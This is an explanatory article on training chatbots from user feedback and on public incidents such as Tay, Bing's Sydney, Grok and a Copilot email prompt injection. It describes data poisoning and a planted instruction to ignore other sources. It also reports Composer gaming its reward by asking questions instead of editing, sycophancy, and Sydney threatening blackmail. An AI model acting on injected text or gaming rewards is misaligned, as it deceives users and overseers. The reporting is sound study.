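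The percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per row. If so, the fall in controversial replies from 17% to 8.5% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise in unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5% could be.

All the signals made the bot ask more questions. Some of the increase came from the selection process, since choosing the most probable of the 20 replies also raised the share of questions to 43%. But asking a question is an easy way to get an answer, as Microsoft had recognised with XiaoIce.

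Joy in a user's response is a poor measure of a chatbot's reply when the user has bad news. If she writes that her father has died, even a good reply probably won't make her next message joyful. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects. They evaluated single replies and never released the new bots to the public, so they couldn't see whether people would tire of all the bots' questions.

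### Chai's thirty days

Chai tested its bots on the public. Its app lets people chat with characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional people. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model to keep users chatting.

The company labelled the last one or more replies before a user left as bad, and all the earlier ones as good. If someone left after the bot's tenth reply, for example, the ninth and tenth might count as bad. These labels are wrong when a user leaves for an unrelated reason, such as a bus arriving, but such errors matter less across millions of conversations. With a second kind of label, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed the app's retry button to get a different one.

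The bot wrote four replies to each message, and the reward model picked the best. The researchers assigned at least 10,000 new users to each version and counted how many were still using the app after 30 days. The figures are increases over the bot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
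| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error for retention are about 4.5 points, so all three versions clearly kept more users. Of the three, the version that lengthened conversations most had the lowest retention. Avoiding replies that annoyed people seems to have mattered more for retention than prolonging each chat.

Irvine and colleagues give only relative figures. A 30% increase could mean that 13 users in 100 came back instead of 10, or 1.3 instead of 1. The paper also looks unfinished, with an "X" in place of some secondary results. More importantly, the researchers did not measure what the bots said to keep people there, or how the users were doing after a month.

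### When coming back is a bad sign

People may stay in a conversation for reasons that should worry the chatbot's designer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations went on more than twice as long after a user or chatbot message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They also lasted longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. A reward model like Chai's could easily learn to favour both kinds of message.

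*Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed chatbot users twice, found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with other people and, in turn, lower well-being. The heaviest users were also the most likely to still be using a chatbot at the second survey. People whose lives are getting worse may turn to chatbots, so this doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the harm. Even so, a company can't assume that people who keep coming back are better off.

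In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tried to reward a chatbot for more than getting users to stay. Most of them work for Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash. They trained a model to predict 39 things a user might do next, including agreeing, complaining, gaining an insight and returning within days. They could then reward any mixture of these and test the result on simulated users who continued 1,500 real conversations.

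Message length was one of the better signals for BlenderBot, but rewarding long messages alone made the simulated users ruminate, and signs of distress became 2.4 percentage points more common. Rewarding agreement alone made the bot sycophantic, yet it achieved 95% of the improvement in predicted retention that came from the full mixture of signals. Signs of distress also fell, so a company that looked only at retention and distress would have considered this bot a success. But users also wrote less, and the researchers concluded that they were disclosing less, not feeling better.

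Zhu and colleagues chose a mixture of 26 signals. In simulation, it increased positive emotion without a clear change in distress, and in a live test, users came back more often. The researchers did not measure whether depression improved, because too few people would have completed the questionnaires. They argue that people must return to benefit, and that heavier use of Ash is associated with greater improvement. But a user who recovers may also stop using the bot, and training it partly on retention does not reward that outcome.

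### What people tell ChatGPT

Users often tell an assistant exactly what is wrong. The WildChat dataset contains over a million conversations with people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, 26.5% of the users' messages repeat or refine a request with some feedback, while only 1.25% express praise.

Praise is also a doubtful signal. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that requests leading to praised replies were slightly more toxic than random ones. When the researchers read these requests, they saw that people often praised a model for answering something it should have refused. Some used praise to encourage it to go further.

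The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite replies that had drawn a complaint, either with the complaint in view or from the original request alone. They then trained two older models on 20,000 rewritten replies of each kind. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. These are the results with WildChat data:

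| Replies used in training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random replies, rewritten | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Replies with complaints, rewritten without them | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Replies with complaints, rewritten using them | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training that used the complaints gave the best scores on the short questions, but on the hard ones it scored worst of the three kinds of training. WildBench requests are mostly clear already, and the researchers suspect that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely. The method of finding complaints may also have caused some of the noise. In conversations the researchers had fully annotated, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of those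 it flagged contained none.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judging models instead. In their experiment with deliberately corrupted answers, the larger model fixed more errors when it had feedback, but a judging model chose its revisions without feedback over those with feedback by 37.8% to 27.2%. Judging models were less accurate on errors they couldn't fix unaided. One picked the correct revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error itself, and 72.2% when it needed feedback. This is good evidence that automatic tests undervalue feedback. But the experiment didn't train a chatbot on the revisions, and overlooked corrections alone seem unlikely to explain Mistral's 20-point fall on WildBench.

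### Filtering the conversations

Meta researchers and their colleagues had more success with WildChat in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They started with a Llama model whose replies beat the original ChatGPT replies 32.5% of the time, as judged by an OpenAI model given each user's history. Training on replies rewritten using users' follow-up messages raised this to 52.0%. Training on replies rewritten without those messages raised it to 46.3%, so the users' words accounted for less than a third of the gain. In a small study, ten people preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time.

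Most of the improvement depended on filtering out bad rewrites and low-quality examples. Without the filter, the gain was only 2.5 points. The filter used a reward model, and developers usually train those on people's comparisons of replies. So the method still relied on judgements people had made elsewhere, even though nobody had to rate these conversations.

Data from 1,268 people also worked better than the same amount of data from ten people, though trolls are harder to catch when each person contributes so little.

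*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* replaces the reward model with a comparison of how probable each word of a reply is with and without the user's next message. Training on 14,000 conversations selected for their feedback raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on hard coding and maths questions from 14.0% to 15.5%. With 14,000 random conversations, the AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7%, and the coding and maths score fell to 13.4%. The method still worked well when users simply changed the subject, because an unrelated message hardly affects the probabilities.

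It also adapted quickly to individuals. After 50 messages from a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preference, the model soon adapted to the new one. This is useful when people change their minds, but the researchers acknowledge that the method can't distinguish them from trolls steering the model towards bad behaviour.

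### The 572 refusals

A few hundred misleading complaints can do a lot of damage to a model even when nobody intends to corrupt it. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 WildChat replies, labeling each one based on the user's next message. About 82% of those messages expressed no clear opinion, so the researchers also counted an engaged follow-up question as mild approval.

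Some users had complained because the assistant rightly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find these complaints and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. With the corrections, the reward model ranked a proper refusal above a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without them. When requests were harmless, leaving out the corrections raised the rate at which the model favored helpful answers from 72.0% to 97.0%, because it had learned to score refusals lower in general.

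So few labels probably had such a large effect because they all agreed, and few other examples in the data taught the model that refusing can be right. Many of the people who complained may sincerely have wanted an answer, and a filter that looks for trolls would have kept their complaints.

### Clarifying questions at Cursor

Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns from people at work, who have less reason to play with it than visitors to a chatbot demo. It learns from reactions such as whether they keep its changes to their code or send a dissatisfied follow-up. In a live comparison, Jackson and colleagues found that this training reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13% and increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%.

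Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions would have been sensible, but nothing in the reward limited them, and Composer edited less and less. Cursor noticed the decline while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

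## How did these episodes change the way chatbots are trained and released?

Most chatbots now keep the same weights while people talk to them, though Tay may not be the reason. Microsoft's leaders have often said that Tay changed the company, but they talked mostly about expecting attacks, testing and accepting responsibility, and much less about whether a chatbot should learn from the public.

### What Microsoft says Tay changed

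In September 2016, six months after Tay's launch, Satya Nadella told Quartz that he had learned from Tay to build AI that could withstand attacks. Companies already prepared for denial-of-service attacks, in which people overload a website with traffic. Nadella wanted similar protection against a "corpus attack", an attempt to pollute the text a program learns from. He also wondered whether a company should "launch in a different corpus first and watch" before releasing a bot to the general public.

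In the same interview, he described a customer service bot that passes hard questions to an employee and learns from the employee's answers. So he still wanted bots to learn from conversations, but from the company's own staff rather than the public. Microsoft also kept using conversations with the public after Tay. Two years later, XiaoIce was still taking most of its replies from its own past conversations.

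Nadella later made a broader claim at the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, saying that Tay "has really influenced our design principles", according to Shepherd in *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for the company's work on responsible AI, Mollman (2023) reported in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*. Scott said this work had reduced internal resistance to releasing Bing's new chatbot. If he was right, Tay helped Microsoft release a chatbot faster. But he was speaking in the week of Bing's launch, when it suited Microsoft to say it had learned from Tay, and within two weeks the company was restricting the new bot because of its strange replies.

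Tay's role in the creation of particular Microsoft departments is harder to establish. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* presents the company's ethics committee and its Office of Responsible AI as responses to Tay, but Natasha Crampton, who ran the office, never mentions Tay in the remarks it quotes. CTech's *Bird's eye view* also reports that Microsoft set up its responsible AI department because of Tay, but Sarah Bird, who led the department's engineers, said only that Tay was "a very important learning experience". Microsoft says it set up the office in 2019, three years after Tay.

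Whatever its origin, the office might have stopped Tay, because it reviews any product that could harm users psychologically. Its role is close to that of the review board Miller and colleagues wanted.

Microsoft's security staff warned, without naming Tay, that attackers don't need to break into a dataset if anyone can add to it. Their post about protecting AI from "abuse, trolling, and extraction" also recommended keeping records of which data influenced a system's decisions. Such records would have shown whether Tay learned its offensive remarks from users.

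Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) left Tay out of their examples of data poisoning in guidance for Microsoft's engineers, but they warned about trolls who misuse a word until an AI bans it, which shuts out people whose name is that word. Zo shut out Muslims in a similar way, although trolls didn't cause it.

The best-documented link is a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, for which Microsoft drew on its experience with Tay, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*. Microsoft and MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, announced the catalogue in Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). Other companies had reason to want one, since only three of the 28 businesses Microsoft surveyed thought they had the tools to secure their systems.

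### "Tay Poisoning"

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) has an entry on Tay, titled "Tay Poisoning", that names "4chan Users" as the attackers, lists Microsoft as the reporter and divides the attack into four steps. According to Law, the catalogue became ATLAS in 2021.

| Step in ATLAS | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Attackers sent Tay messages on Twitter | Certain |
| They coordinated to exploit Tay's use of conversations as training data | 4chan users shared instructions, but Microsoft never explained how Tay learned |
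| They skewed Tay's data with "repeat after me" | They used the command, but nobody has shown that Tay saved what it repeated |
| Tay then used the language unprompted with innocent users | Tay made some offensive remarks unprompted, but nobody has traced one to another user's message |

The ATLAS entry may still be right, since Microsoft helped create the catalogue and knew how Tay worked, so the last two steps could rest on inside knowledge. Microsoft staff also cited Tay as an early example of data poisoning in a post on machine learning security. But the entry includes no conversations or logs that outsiders could use to check it.

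On the blog Exploring Possibility Space, Russell Thomas opposed what he called the "blame AI" argument. He blamed Tay's "repeat after me" command, and when he searched for cases of Tay later reusing text that users had dictated to it, he found none. He also recommended articles by critics who blamed Tay's inadequate blacklist and the poor filtering of its original data.

The cause of Tay's offensive tweets matters to developers who use ATLAS to decide what to protect. If trolls poisoned Tay's data, developers should guard the data a bot collects after launch. But if Tay mostly repeated text on command and drew on data it already had, that precaution would have prevented few of the tweets. Removing the command, cleaning the original data and checking Tay's replies would then have helped more.

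### Other reasons to keep the weights fixed

Developers now commonly keep a model's weights fixed during use, retrain it in batches on filtered data, hire people to attack it before release, and give access to a limited group first. Tay is a good argument for all four practices, but developers would have had strong reasons to adopt them anyway.

Long before Tay, researchers usually trained a model, tested it and then released it with fixed weights. Keeping the weights fixed also costs less, since live updates require the developer to keep training the model while it serves users. Even a single round of retraining can be expensive, as it was for BlenderBot 3x.

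Another reason to keep a chatbot's weights fixed is that everyone can then test and examine the same model. If a model changes every hour, a tester who finds it safe on Monday has learned little about the model people will use on Tuesday. When a user reports a terrible reply, the developer may no longer have the version that produced it.

Training on batches of saved chats, instead of learning from each conversation as it happens, can also protect privacy, because the developer has time to remove people's addresses first. This helps only if the developer does it, and Scatter Lab didn't when it trained Lee Luda.

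Testing by hired attackers is more closely connected to what Nadella said about foreseeing attacks. Microsoft (2024) dates its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, to 2018. The team tests products before and after release. Among other things, it looks for harmful content and for ordinary security problems such as leaks of confidential data, so Tay can't be the only reason it exists.

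Staged access has a separate history. In 2019, OpenAI first released a small version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model for spam and fake news. Microsoft's problem with Tay, by contrast, was what the bot itself posted. According to MITRE, researchers at Brown University recreated the full GPT-2 model before OpenAI released it. They rebuilt its training data from OpenAI's published description and adapted a similar public model.

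### Sydney and the long conversations

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023 as a limited preview for selected people in more than 169 countries. In some long conversations, it took on a persona called Sydney. It told New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. AI Business' *Microsoft Curbs Bing AI Chatbot After Weird Behavior* reported that it also threatened users with blackmail and claimed to have stolen nuclear codes, and concluded that Microsoft had failed to learn from Tay.

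Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Both effects come from text in the current conversation, so a hostile user could make Bing hostile without changing its replies to anyone else.

Microsoft's solution fits this explanation. In a follow-up, also called *The new Bing & Edge*, it limited people to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. Starting a new conversation removes the text that caused the problem. If users had been changing the weights, the problem would have carried over into new conversations. A ban on live learning would therefore not have prevented Sydney's behavior.

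More testing of long conversations might have revealed Bing's problems before its release. Bird told CTech that the technology "was not fully tested until it reached the users". Her team studied examples that people sent in and adjusted the system daily, including its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. Microsoft thought it couldn't do all of this work in a laboratory, and Meta had made the same argument for releasing BlenderBot 3. But Microsoft already knew from XiaoIce that people would chat for hours, so it could have paid a few testers to have long conversations with Bing.

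User ratings were of little use for detecting problems in long conversations with Bing. In the first week, 71% of the ratings people gave its answers were thumbs up. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so the average rating would have barely changed even if all of those had gone badly.

Outside text did reach other people through Bing's search results. ChatGPT had falsely named Jonathan Turley, a law professor, as someone accused of sexual harassment, and he wrote a newspaper column disputing the accusation. When a Washington Post reporter asked Bing about it, Bing repeated the accusation and cited Turley's column as a source. The column had changed Bing's answer without anyone retraining the model.

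### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on X, formerly Twitter. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said the cause of these posts was active for 16 hours, about as long as Tay's first appearance on the same site.

xAI blamed an update to code that runs before the model writes a reply. In a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company said the update made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. It said this was independent of the underlying language model.

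The update instructed Grok to reply to a post "just like a human", according to Israel National News. It also included the line "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. If Grok followed these instructions in a thread full of neo-Nazi jokes, it might well have joined in.

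If this explanation is right, users' posts strongly affected Grok's replies, but only as text it read before replying. The next person to talk to it in an ordinary thread would have got the same model with the same bad instructions, so banning live learning wouldn't have helped. xAI could instead have tested the new instructions on extremist threads before release and checked Grok's replies before posting them.

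xAI's account warrants caution because the company launched a new model, Grok 4, that same week, so it had an interest in blaming code rather than its models. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that a few days before the posts, xAI had publicly changed Grok's instructions to say that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek thought Grok's training, which included posts from X, had probably contributed too. In its apology, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, xAI attributed the offending instructions to an "unintended action". Outsiders can't tell how much damage came from that mistake and how much from the instruction xAI had published deliberately.

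If training on X posts did contribute, users' text could influence Grok in two ways, neither of which involved live learning. It could shape the weights during training and, months later, set the tone of a particular thread. Better filtering of the training data could have reduced the first effect, and xAI dealt with the second by removing the faulty code.

### Strangers' text in a shared store

A chatbot with fixed weights can still repeat what a stranger wrote if it searches a database that strangers can add to. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, saves incoming emails in a database it can search. MITRE records that in August 2024 researchers at the security company Zenity sent an email containing false bank details for a supplier, along with instructions telling Copilot to rely on that email and ignore other sources. An employee who then asked Copilot for the supplier's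 bank details would get the attacker's account.

The attack worked without changing Copilot's weights. It resembles teaching SimSimi to answer a classmate's name with an insult, though here the victim may transfer money as a result. A company that bans live updates to the weights still has to decide who may add text to a store the model reads from, and whether the model may follow instructions found there.

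### Training on conversations in 2026

Developers of consumer assistants, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still train on many of their users' chats, but what people type can affect the weights only in a later version of the model.

Batch retraining can still introduce problems. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, although the company had trained and tested the update before releasing it.

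Cursor can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, every five hours, which leaves much less time to test each one. The short cycle lets Cursor quickly correct a habit it notices after release, such as asking too many questions, but it also means that testing could miss a bad habit several times a day. Composer's users are mostly programmers who need working code, so its record doesn't show how well a five-hour cycle would handle a coordinated attempt to corrupt the model, like the one 4chan users made with Tay.
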